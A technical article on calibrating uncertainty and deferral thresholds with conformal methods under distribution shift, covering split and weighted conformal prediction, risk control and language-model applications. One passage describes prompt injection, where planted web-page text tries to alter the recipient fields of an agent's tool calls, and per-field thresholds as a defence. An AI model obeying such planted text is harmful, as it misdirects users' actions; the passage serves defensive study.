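# Recalibrating Uncertainty Thresholds Under Distribution Shift: Weighted and Adaptive Conformal Methods

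## How an uncertainty threshold is calibrated, and what distribution shift does to it

In selective prediction, a predictive model answers some cases and withholds an answer on others. The system computes an uncertainty score for each case and compares it with a cut-off called the deferral threshold. It acts if the score is below the threshold and abstains or hands the case to a human if the score is above it.

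Choosing the threshold is the hard part because uncertainty scores are heuristics. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, point out that a language model can produce an unsupported answer while its measured uncertainty is low. A threshold picked by eye therefore carries no guarantee about how often the system will be wrong. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, turns almost any score into a threshold with a proven error rate, however poor the underlying model, as long as new cases resemble those used for calibration.

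Distribution shift breaks that condition. Remedies range from reweighting the calibration data to adjusting the threshold after every outcome, and each preserves a different part of the original guarantee.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces to work from 2002. It starts from a trained model and a nonconformity score, a number that is higher when a candidate answer fits the model's prediction worse. For a classifier, a simple choice is one minus the probability the model assigns to the candidate.

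The user then picks a target error rate α, say 0.1, and sets aside n calibration cases that played no part in training and whose true answers are on record. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the nonconformity score of the true answer in each calibration case.
2. Sort the n scores and take the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest (the brackets mean rounding up).
3. For a new case, put every candidate answer whose score is no higher than this cut-off into a prediction set.

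With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, because 0.9 × 101 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91. If that score is 0.7, the prediction set for a new case contains every option to which the model assigns a probability of at least 30%. The set may contain from zero to three options.

Coverage, which is how often the prediction set contains the true answer, is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

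The proof ranks the 100 calibration scores together with the still unknown score of the new case's true answer. Under exchangeability, and if no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 101 ranks. The prediction set contains the true answer if its score is at or below the cut-off, which is the 91st smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score is among the 91 smallest of the 101 scores, so the set contains the true answer with probability 91/101, or 90.1%.

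The arithmetic also explains the "+1" in the formula. The ordinary 90% quantile of 100 scores is the 90th smallest, which by the same count would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%. The correction has a large effect when there are very few calibration cases. For α = 0.1 and eight cases, the required score is the ninth smallest, which does not exist. By convention, the cut-off is then set to infinity, and the prediction set includes every possible answer, which guarantees coverage but is uninformative.

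The coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy, although a bad model produces larger prediction sets. It does require the score function to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. An engineer who compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the better one and then calibrates it on the same cases can no longer rely on the 1 − α coverage guarantee.

### One calibration set or the average over all of them

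The 90% in this guarantee is marginal coverage, an average over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. But an operator usually calibrates once and then uses that threshold for months. The operator therefore cares about training-conditional coverage, the probability that the next prediction set contains the true answer given the data already seen.

Angelopoulos and colleagues work out how far the two can differ. For independent draws from one distribution, with no ties and (1 − α)(n + 1) a whole number, training-conditional coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). Its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At α = 0.1, a calibration set of about 100 cases gives a standard deviation of roughly three percentage points, so an unlucky operator could easily have 86% or 87% coverage without being able to notice. With 1,000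 cases, the standard deviation drops to about one point, and the chance of coverage below 85% is less than 1%.

An operator can guard against an unlucky calibration set by calibrating at a slightly stricter level than α. The required margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This high-probability guarantee requires independent draws, a stronger assumption than the exchangeability needed for marginal coverage. Independence is needed because the distribution of the calibration scores has to converge to the true score distribution as n grows.

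### From a prediction set to a decision to defer

The simplest rule for acting on a prediction set is to answer when it contains exactly one option and to defer when it contains several or none. An answer can then be wrong only if the set excludes the true answer, so the probability that the system answers and is wrong is at most α.

That probability runs over all cases, the deferred ones included. A user who receives an answer cares about something else, the error rate among the cases the system chose to answer, which is the selective risk. To get from one to the other, divide by the answer rate, the share of cases on which the system acts. With α = 0.1 and an answer rate of 50%, up to 20% of the answers may be wrong. With an answer rate of 10%, the guarantee is compatible with every single answer being wrong. (Older work on selective prediction calls the answer rate "coverage", which has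 caused a good deal of confusion with the conformal sense of the word.)

Conformal risk control is more direct because it calibrates the deferral threshold itself, without a prediction set. It replaces "the set missed the true answer" with any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. One such loss equals 1 when the system answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The procedure averages the loss over the n calibration cases for each candidate threshold, then picks the least cautious threshold whose average is at most α − (1 − α)/n. With 200 cases and α = 0.1, the limit is 0.0955, which allows 19 confident errors in the calibration set, compared with 20 under the naive rule. The expected loss on a new exchangeable case is then at most α. If the loss instead records whether a prediction set misses the true answer, the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction.

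Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, applied this to language models that solve each problem 16 times and choose an answer by weighted vote. The winning answer's share of the vote serves as the confidence, and the system abstains when that share is too low. On MATH-Hard, the hardest part of a collection of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B got 53.4% of problems right when it had to answer all of them. With a threshold calibrated at α = 0.10, it answered 55% of the problems and gave a wrong answer on 9.4% of all problems, just within the 10% target. That target limits wrong answers as a share of all problems, including those the system abstains on. On the problems it answered, its accuracy was 83.2%, so about one answer in six was wrong.

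Gu and colleagues define their target clearly, and their result is legitimate, but the result shows how easily a reader can confuse the two quantities. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the error rate given an answer is more useful, because anyone can observe whether the system has answered. However, their bound on this rate has a gap, because it treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as the exact probability of a correct answer when it is only an estimate.

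Conformal risk control cannot use selective risk directly as its loss, because selective risk is a ratio, and a stricter threshold may raise it by discarding more right answers than wrong ones. The usual alternative is Learn-then-Test, which fixes a finite list of candidate thresholds in advance, tests whether the risk at each could exceed α, corrects for the number of tests, and deploys only a threshold that passes.

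Dong and Shinnou calibrate this way. For each of K candidate thresholds, they count the accepted calibration answers and the errors among them, then compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate at level δ/K, where δ is the tolerated chance that the whole procedure fails. They keep the most permissive threshold whose bound is at most α. If none qualifies, the procedure returns no threshold. The simpler of their two bounds adds √(ln(K/δ)/2m) to the observed error rate among m accepted answers. With 20 candidates, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 accepted answers, this margin is about 5.5 percentage points, so certifying a selective risk of 10% requires an observed error rate of no more than 4.5%. The other bound, the exact Clopper-Pearson binomial bound, is often less conservative when the system accepts few answers.

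The theorem requires the division by K, but the paper's pseudocode leaves it out. Dong and Shinnou state their assumption as exchangeability, but their proof uses independent draws, because proofs of high-probability statements like this one generally need independence.

Selection causes the same problem for prediction sets. If an analyst follows up only the cases with a high predicted value, coverage among those cases may be well below 1 − α even though overall coverage meets that level. When the selection rule ignores the order of the cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues correct this by computing the cut-off from only those calibration cases that the rule would also have selected.

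### What can change after calibration

All of these procedures, whichever error they control, assume that future data will resemble the calibration set. This assumption can fail in several ways, and which corrections are possible depends on how it fails.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, a tax office's question-answering system receives a different mix of questions each filing season. Under label shift, the mix of correct answers changes but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but those who have it show the same symptoms as last year. These are the tractable cases because the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a case is in deployment than in the calibration data, depends only on the input under covariate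 shift and only on the answer under label shift. Weights built from this ratio can restore coverage.

The relation between input and answer may also change. When parliament changes a tax rate, the correct answer to a question about that rate changes too. Old calibration cases then have the wrong labels, and examining the inputs alone will not reveal the error.

Finally, the model itself may change even when the data distribution does not. A vendor may replace a language model with a newer version, or someone may adjust how it samples its output. The inputs and correct answers remain exchangeable, but the old cut-off comes from one model's scores and the new scores come from another's, so the rank argument no longer applies. Dong and Shinnou explicitly require the deployed model and its decoding randomness to stay fixed. How much damage actual updates do has to be measured.

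### A threshold that was right for the old mix

A correct calibration can go wrong when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a system handles routine and rare cases, and at the chosen threshold its prediction set misses the true answer in 5% of the routine cases and 55% of the rare ones. The calibration data are 90% routine and 10% rare, but later the mix becomes half and half.

| | Error rate at the threshold | Share of calibration data | Share after the shift |
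|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 5% | 90% | 50% |
| Rare cases | 55% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall error rate | | 10% | 30% |

Before the shift, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, exactly on target. After it, the rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 55% = 30%. Pure covariate shift has tripled the error rate, even though the model is no worse at either kind of case and the threshold has not moved. The same calculation works for the probability of answering and being wrong. Selective risk requires weighting the two kinds by their shares of the answered cases, which depend on how often the system defers on each.

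The 55% was already there, but the average over the calibration mix concealed it, because marginal coverage permits a high error rate in a small group as long as a large group has a low enough rate to offset it. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in language-model agents that act by filling in the fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and body of an email. An attacker who plants text in a web page may try to change those fields. The fields that matter most, those that determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of all fields in the paper's data, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields still permits a rate of about 8% in them. In one benchmark, a threshold calibrated to a 10% limit let through violations in only 2.9% of fields overall, but in 100% of the attacked recipient-type fields.

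Their remedy is a separate threshold for each type of field, which would also help in the routine/rare example. If the system had one threshold for routine cases and another for rare ones, each calibrated to 10%, no change in the mix could push the overall rate above 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the general principle that if coverage holds conditionally on the input, it holds under every covariate shift.

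But someone has to name the groups beforehand, and each group needs enough calibration cases. With m cases in a group, the lowest error rate that conformal risk control can certify is 1/(m + 1). For fields that hold credentials, Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 calibration examples in any split of the data. The lowest certifiable rate, averaged over splits, ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% depending on the model. This was far above the 1% they wanted, so they had to pool these fields with other high-risk ones.

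### How bad a stale threshold can get

If nobody knows the groups or the kind of shift, one general bound remains. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Once the threshold is in place, "this case produces an error" is such an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than the distance:

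error rate after the shift ≤ α + total variation distance between old and new data.

As before, the left-hand side is an average over calibration sets. The bound covers every kind of shift in the previous section, provided "data" includes everything that determines an error. If the model has changed, the data must include its output, because the threshold can be badly wrong even when the distance between old and new questions and answers is zero. For selective risk, the operator can apply the same bound to the probability that the model answers and is wrong, then divide by the new answer rate, which is observable.

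Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a related result for data with any joint distribution, including dependent data. The loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum of distances, one for each calibration case. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if that case were swapped with the new one. Giving old cases little weight reduces the sum when recent cases are more like the new one.

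In the routine/rare example, the share of rare cases rises from 10% to 50%, so the total variation distance is 0.4 and the bound on the error rate is 50%. The actual error rate is 30%, but no tighter bound can be derived from the distance alone. A system that erred on every rare case and no routine one would also have a 10% error rate at calibration, and the same shift would raise it to exactly 50%. Total variation measures how far the mix has moved, regardless of whether it moved towards cases the model gets wrong. If the shift were to routine cases only, the distance would be 0.1 and the bound 20%, but the error rate would fall to 5%.

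The looseness would be tolerable if one could compute the bound, but the distance is seldom known. The new data do not exist at calibration time, and they later arrive as inputs without answers, while the distance depends on both. Under pure covariate shift, the inputs would be enough in principle. But inputs such as documents or images have so many dimensions that two samples hardly ever share an identical item, so comparing the samples directly would give a distance near 1 even if nothing had changed. Better estimates require assumptions about the shape of the distributions, which conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

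Only the nonconformity scores are compared with the cut-off, so the problem can be reduced to how far their distribution has shifted. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this distance can be far smaller than the distance between the distributions of the cases themselves. Score distributions are also much easier to compare, because each score is a single number. But the relevant score is that of the true answer, so computing it requires labelled cases from the new distribution. An operator with enough of these to estimate the distance could instead count the errors directly or recalibrate.

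## Reweighting calibration data by likelihood ratios

When the mix of inputs changes, the new inputs usually arrive long before their correct answers. Under pure covariate shift, the operator can recalibrate without those answers, because the old labelled cases still show how well the model does on each kind of input, although they come in the wrong proportions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which corrects the proportions by giving each calibration case a weight.

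### The weighted threshold

The weight of an input x is its likelihood ratio w(x), the probability of x in deployment divided by its probability in the calibration data. In the routine/rare example, rare cases go from 10% of the data to 50%, so each rare case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Routine cases fall from 90% to 50% and get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. For a new input x, the procedure is:

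1. Compute the weights of the n calibration cases and of x itself.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all n + 1 weights, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
3. Attach each calibration case's share to its nonconformity score. Attach the new case's share to a score of infinity, because its true score is unknown.
4. Starting from the smallest score, add up the shares until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at which this happens is the threshold.
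5. Put every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the threshold into the prediction set.

If all weights are equal, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the shares unchanged, so the likelihood ratio need only be known up to a constant factor.

Suppose the calibration set has 90 routine and 10 rare cases, with weights that add up to 100. If the new case is rare, its weight of 5 brings the total to 105, and α = 0.1 allows a weight of 10.5 above the threshold. Subtracting the new case's weight leaves room for only one of the ten rare calibration cases, whereas the unweighted threshold missed the true answer in 55% of rare cases. If the new case is routine, its weight is only 0.56, and one rare and eight routine calibration cases can lie above the threshold. The threshold therefore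 varies a little with the new input. If the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer.

The same weights can calibrate a deferral threshold directly. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) formulates the problem for the same kind of loss as conformal risk control. With weights, conformal risk control takes a weighted average of the calibration losses and counts the new case as an error with its own weight.

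### Weighted exchangeability

The proof for split conformal prediction relied on the new score being equally likely to have any rank. This is no longer true after a shift, but the probability of each rank is still easy to work out.

Suppose we have one case from the old data and one from the new. One is routine and the other is rare, but we don't know which came from where. The chance of drawing a routine old case and a rare new one is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the chance of the opposite is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The rare case is therefore nine times as likely as the routine one to be the new case, which matches the ratio of the rare case's weight to the routine case's weight.

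With n + 1 cases, the joint density of the arrangement in which case i is the new one equals the product of the calibration densities at all n + 1 cases, multiplied by w(xᵢ). The product is the same for every arrangement, so it cancels, and the probability that case i is the new one is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. The new score is therefore a random draw from the weighted scores, so it lies at or below their (1 − α) quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the unknown new score with infinity when computing the quantile does not change whether the actual new score lies at or below it, so the procedure can compute the threshold without knowing that score.

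Tibshirani and colleagues call the underlying property weighted exchangeability. It holds if the joint density is a product of one weight function per case and a factor that ignores the order of the cases. Independent draws from different distributions have this property, and so do some kinds of dependent data. (Weighted martingales, which some sequential tests for shift use, build on it too.)

The guarantee requires that the relation between input and answer stay the same, and that every kind of input that occurs in deployment had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. Without ties, split conformal prediction has coverage of at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so its sets are never much too cautious. The weighted method has no comparable upper limit on coverage, because a single case with a large weight can move the threshold a long way.

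### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, each with five input variables such as frequency and angle of attack. They used a quarter of the data to fit a linear regression, a quarter for calibration and half for testing. To create a covariate shift of known size, they resampled the test cases with probabilities that depended exponentially on two of the inputs. They repeated this for 5,000 random splits, with a coverage target of 90%.

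| Calibration method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | Not shifted | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true ratio | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated ratio | Shifted | 91.0% |

The shift lowered the unweighted method's coverage by eight percentage points, and weighting recovered the full loss on average. But coverage varied more from one split to the next than it had without a shift.

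### Fewer effective cases and a more variable error rate

Weighting increases this variability because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the quantile. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common rule of thumb for the loss of precision. In the routine/rare example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 278, so the effective sample size is 10,000/278, or about 36. The threshold computed from the operator's 100 labelled cases is therefore about as variable as an unweighted one computed from 36.

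This rule worked very well on the airfoil data. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on unshifted data and cut the calibration set to the effective number of cases, the spread of coverage almost exactly matched that of the weighted method.

For an unweighted threshold at α = 0.1, going from 100 calibration cases to 36 raises the standard deviation of the realised error rate from about three percentage points to about five. A more exact formula comes from Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. In large samples, the variance of the realised error rate is approximately

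[α²K² + (1 − 2α)M]/n,

where K² is the average weight of a new case, and M is the same average with the weight counted as zero whenever the prediction set contains the true answer. Here K² is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.78. If errors are equally common in routine and rare cases, M is 0.278 and the standard deviation is 5 points, as the effective sample size predicts. If all the errors fall on rare cases, M is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 6.5 points, which is what 21 unweighted cases would give.

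The rare cases in the example are the harder ones, so the true figure is closer to 6.5. An operator who aims for a 10% error rate could easily get 4% or 16%, and would need between 280 and 480 calibration cases to bring the spread back to three points. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, found the same pattern in four public datasets. Weighting kept average coverage above the target, but extreme coverage values became more common across calibration sets.

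### Certifying the threshold actually deployed

The realised error rate of a weighted threshold is centred near α, so it exceeds α for about half of all calibration sets, as Pournaderi's simulations confirm. The operator can guard against this as in the unweighted case, by calibrating at a stricter target, α − γ, with γ large enough that the realised error rate exceeds α with probability at most δ.

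Pournaderi and Xiang bounded the probability of a bad calibration set, but their bound contained an unknown constant, so nobody could compute γ from it. The September 2026 result removes the constant with a short argument. If a threshold calibrated at α has a realised error rate above α + γ, it must lie below the fixed score that a share α + γ of new cases exceed. The calibration cases below that score then carry at least 1 − α of the total weight, although their expected share is only 1 − α − γ. A standard concentration inequality bounds the probability of an excess this large.

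The margin depends on how large the weights are. Earlier bounds used the largest possible weight, which can be far too pessimistic. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of the new cases, so each member has a weight of about 21. A bound based on the maximum effectively divides the size of the calibration set by 21, even though 99% of new cases are unaffected. The new bound depends mainly on the average weight among the fraction α of new cases with the highest weights. For α = 5%, that average is 5.2.

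This refinement does little for the routine/rare example, because half of all new cases have the maximum weight of 5. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 100 calibration cases, Pournaderi's formula gives γ = 0.20. This is more than α, so the operator can certify only full sets. Certifying smaller sets requires about 330 calibration cases. With 1,000, γ is 0.054, and the operator has to calibrate at a target error rate of 4.6% to certify an error rate of 10%.

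Clipping, which caps all weights at some maximum, reduces the margin but introduces a bias. Clipped weights are the correct weights for a slightly different mix of inputs, and the guarantee for the real mix weakens by the total variation distance between the two. In Pournaderi's subgroup example, a cap of 1 reduces the largest weight from 21 to about 1 and weakens the guarantee by only one percentage point, so the target falls from 5% to 4%. In the routine/rare example, lowering the weight of rare cases from 5 to 4 raises the effective sample size only from 36 to 43. It also implies a mix with 44.4% rare cases instead of 50%, which uses up 5.6 points of a 10-point error budget. Clipping is therefore worthwhile when the heavily weighted cases are a small part of the new data.

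The best cap also depends on the amount of calibration data. In the subgroup example with 2,000 calibration cases, the certified sets were typically 19% wider than uncertified ones when the weights weren't clipped, and 13.5% wider with a cap of 5. With 20,000 cases, no clipping was best, and the certified sets were only 5% wider. The operator must choose the cap before looking at the labels.

At 2,000 cases, ignoring the weights did slightly better than either. Calibrating on the old data at 4% instead of 5%, to allow for a total variation distance of one percentage point, made the sets 11.7% wider. The crude bound from the previous section can therefore beat reweighting when the shift is small and the calibration set is modest.

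All these margins shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but only if the weights are not too extreme. In a November follow-up, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) proves that this rate holds exactly when K², the average weight of a new case, is finite, even if the weights have no upper bound. If K² is infinite, the spread shrinks more slowly. For example, when the probability of a weight above t falls roughly as t^(−1.5), the spread shrinks in proportion to 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as many cases instead of four.

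### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

So far the weights were known, but in practice the operator usually has to estimate them. A standard way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. This requires the new inputs but not their labels.

In the routine/rare example, 100 old and 100 new inputs include 90 old and 50 new routine inputs, and 10 old and 50 new rare ones. A good classifier therefore gives a routine input a 36% probability of being new and a rare input 83%. Dividing each probability by its complement gives the odds, 0.56 and 5, which are the weights. If the two samples differ in size, all the odds change by the same factor, which cancels out.

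In the airfoil experiment, weights from logistic regression and from random forests both gave an average coverage of 91.0%. The conditions were favourable because the data had only five features and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The more flexible random forests sometimes estimated a probability of 1 that a data point came from the shifted distribution, which would have given it an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore kept the estimated probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Even so, the random-forest weights sometimes produced much longer prediction intervals.

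A wrong estimate of the likelihood ratio weakens the guarantee in the same way as clipping. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) points out that any estimated ratio is the exact ratio for some surrogate distribution of inputs. The full guarantee holds for that surrogate, and the coverage lost in moving to the real distribution is at most the mean absolute error of the weights. If the estimated weights average 1 over the calibration distribution, the loss is at most half that error.

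Suppose the operator estimates from the classifier that 30% of new cases are rare, when the true share is 50%. The estimated weights are then 0.78 for common cases and 3 for rare ones, instead of 0.56 and 5. Their mean absolute error is 0.4, so the bound allows the error rate to rise from 10% to 30%. The rate cannot actually exceed 16.7%. It reaches that level if all the errors fall on rare cases, because the estimate understates their share by a factor of 5/3.

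The bound is also often loose because errors in the weights matter only if they are related to the nonconformity score. In one of Pournaderi's simulations, a kernel density estimate, which assumes little about the shape of the shift, was so inaccurate that the bound allowed a loss of 19 percentage points. The actual discrepancy was about 0.3 points, since most of the error was in input features that did not affect the score. The estimate was still useless for certification because its largest weight was 36, while the true maximum was about 4. The margin γ was 0.20 for a target of 0.1.

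Small samples can cause undercoverage even when the estimated weights are right on average. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) shows this for label shift, where the weights depend on the correct class. The paper estimates the weights from a classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for each correct class. Combining the matrix with the share of each prediction in the new data gives an estimate of how common each class has become. With 100 labelled old cases and 100 unlabelled new ones, using the estimated weights pushed coverage clearly below the 90% target, while the true weights kept it at the target.

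Li and colleagues compute confidence intervals for the entries of the confusion matrix and for the predicted shares, then find all the weights consistent with them. Prediction sets that allow for all these weights remain valid in small samples but are larger. Pournaderi describes a similar correction for covariate shift. If the operator has a lower and an upper limit for each weight, cases below a candidate threshold get their lower limit and cases above it get their upper limit, which is always the cautious choice.

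### When the answers change as well

Even a perfect estimate of w(x) cannot correct for a change in the relation between input and answer. Suppose the operator in the routine/rare example has reweighted perfectly, and the prediction sets now miss the correct answer in 1% of routine cases and 19% of rare ones, an average of 10%. A new tax rule then changes the correct answer for 30% of routine questions, but the prediction sets for those questions still contain only the old answers. The error rate rises to about 31% on routine cases and 25% overall.

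*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* does not assume that the relation between inputs and answers stays fixed, and its guarantee includes a penalty for any change. Unlabelled inputs contain no information about the size of that penalty, so to estimate it the operator needs at least some labelled new cases or a defensible limit on how much the answers may have changed.

### Reweighting prompts for language models

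The ratio is much harder to estimate for text. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that computing the probability of an entire sequence is generally intractable unless the distribution has a convenient form, such as that of a model that generates text one token at a time. If an agent's own change of policy caused the shift, it may be possible to calculate the ratio exactly, but for ordinary prompts there is no formula for the old or new distribution.

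Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, therefore replace each prompt with an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They train a classifier to distinguish the embeddings of the calibration prompts from those of a batch of unlabelled new prompts, and convert its probabilities into weights as above. They also replace the new prompt's own weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, because unfamiliar prompts would otherwise often produce full sets. With this change, the whole batch shares a single threshold.

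The experiments used a version of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 10,000 questions from 17 subjects and six options per question. Each experiment used one subject for calibration and another for testing, covering all 272 ordered pairs, with a coverage target of 90%. The 16 open models came from older families such as Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral. The classifier had to estimate the shift from little data, since the embeddings had 384 dimensions and subjects averaged fewer than 600 questions.

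With standard conformal prediction, every model had pairs of subjects with coverage well below 90%, and for several models even the median pair was below 90%. Reweighting raised the median coverage for all 16 models and made severe undercoverage rarer, but it also made the prediction sets somewhat larger. Lin and colleagues present these results only as plots, so the gain is hard to quantify precisely.

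They argue that the method corrects for the shift rather than just enlarging all sets, because coverage improved most in the pairs where the standard method did worst. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since those pairs also had the most room to improve and a uniformly stricter threshold would probably have produced a similar pattern. The paper does not include that comparison, but it does report that coverage falls under large shifts when the new prompt's substitute weight is reduced. This suggests that part of the gain comes from extra caution rather than from the weights on the calibration cases.

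Whether such weights are likelihood ratios depends on how they use the embeddings. Raw similarity to the new prompt is not a likelihood ratio between old and new data, because without a shift the true ratio is 1 for every prompt, but similarity still varies between calibration prompts. Tibshirani and colleagues show that similarity weights are the correct ratio for a different target, an imaginary population concentrated around one point chosen in advance. The resulting guarantee is an average over that neighbourhood and does not apply to a procedure that moves the centre to each new prompt.

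Lin and colleagues' classifier estimates the likelihood ratio of the embeddings, not of the prompts. Even a perfect estimate would restore coverage only if the distribution of scores for a given embedding stayed the same after the shift. Two tax questions that differ only in the year may have almost identical embeddings, even if the model answers accurately only for the earlier year. If users start asking about the later year, the error rate rises while the embeddings hardly change. A pure covariate shift in the prompts then changes the relation between embedding and answer, which weights cannot correct.

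Lin and colleagues' theorem allows for this. Like the bound of Angelopoulos and colleagues for dependent data, it subtracts a weighted sum of total variation distances from 1 − α, but these distances are between score distributions. The sum is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions, but checking this requires labelled answers from the new domain. Without them, the method's correction is plausible, but its error rate is unknown.

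Reweighting also requires the old data to contain every kind of new input, which may not hold when calibrating on one subject and testing on another. If all the calibration questions are about law and all the new ones are about physics, there is no finite ratio to estimate. The operator cannot learn how often the model is wrong about physics by reweighting law questions.

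## When the prediction set contains everything: unfamiliar inputs as a signal to defer

Weighted conformal prediction automatically enlarges the prediction set for inputs that the calibration data hardly represent, such as physics questions after calibration on law questions. If an input's likelihood ratio is large enough, the set contains every possible answer, and a system that answers only when the set contains exactly one option will defer.

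### When the set becomes full

Let W be the sum of the calibration weights and w(x) the weight of the new input. The calibration cases together hold a share W/(W + w(x)) of the total weight, and the rest sits at a score of infinity. If the calibration cases' share is below 1 − α, no finite score can reach the required total, so the threshold is infinite and the set is full. This happens when

w(x)/(W + w(x)) > α, or equivalently w(x) > α/(1 − α) × W.

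With W = 100, the limit on w(x) is 11.1 at α = 0.1, 5.3 at α = 0.05 and 1.01 at α = 0.01. Rare inputs in the routine/rare example have a weight of 5, so they get a finite threshold at α = 0.1 and α = 0.05 but a full set at α = 0.01. If all weights equal 1, the condition becomes n < (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.1 this means fewer than nine calibration cases, which is why eight were too few in the unweighted example.

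True likelihood ratios average 1 over the calibration distribution, so W is usually close to n. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, an input must therefore be about 111 times as common in deployment as in the calibration data to produce a full set. The same limit also applies to weighted conformal risk control: if the new case's share of the weight exceeds α, no deferral threshold qualifies and the system has to defer.

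If an input type never occurs in the calibration distribution, its likelihood ratio has a zero in the denominator. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, but it can be treated as a limit. As the type's calibration probability shrinks towards zero, its weight grows without bound and its share of the total approaches 1, so treating the weight as infinite gives a full set. With exact ratios, the coverage guarantee still holds under this extension. The familiar inputs, taken separately, are a covariate shift of the calibration data, so the theorem still applies to them, and for unfamiliar inputs the full set contains the true answer.

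The last step assumes that the list of possible answers is complete. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the next case has a 50% chance of belonging to a class nobody has seen before. A set built only from known classes then has at most 50% coverage, even if it includes all of them. The paper's method can add a "joker" symbol that stands for every unseen class. Deferring on a full set is safe with or without the joker, but a human reviewer who has to choose from the listed answers needs the joker.

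### Testing the case for automatic deferral

Ordinary conformal prediction gives an unfamiliar input the same threshold as any other, so its prediction set can be small and wrong. As *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes, the conformal guarantee does not control how a model extrapolates beyond its calibration data. Weighted conformal prediction gives a full set to an input for which there is no evidence, so the system defers without needing a separate detector or cut-off for unfamiliar inputs.

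*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested this on seven engineering datasets with a 95% coverage target. In five of them, the hardest test used only inputs outside the training range. For example, a model trained on concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older concrete. The weighted method returned an infinite interval, the equivalent of a full set, for 98% of these out-of-range inputs on average.

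On a dataset of building designs, it did so for every input, whereas two unweighted conformal methods had coverage of only 3% and 4%. Both used decision trees, which predict a constant value beyond the range of their training data. Calibration could not correct this because it widened the intervals only by the amount that had been enough within the old range.

These results support the argument, but it assumes, among other things, that the estimated ratio is large where there are no old data. The classifier that estimates the ratio has seen no old inputs there, so its output depends on how its formula extrapolates. In the five extrapolation datasets, the true ratio was infinite for every new input, so every finite interval resulted from an estimation error. Finite intervals occurred for 3% of the concrete inputs, and only 67% of them contained the true value, though this figure is rough because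 it comes from about eight inputs per run. A very flexible classifier may also make the opposite error, separating two samples by chance details and assigning huge weights to familiar inputs.

The calculation must also preserve large weights, and common ways of stabilising them do not. For example, Tibshirani and colleagues capped the random forest's probabilities at 0.99, which limits the odds used as weights to 99. If the calibration weights average 1 and α = 0.1, a full set requires a weight above n/9. With 891 or more calibration cases, no input can produce a full set under this cap, however unfamiliar it is. Lin and colleagues deliberately removed the signal by using their substitute weight for new prompts.

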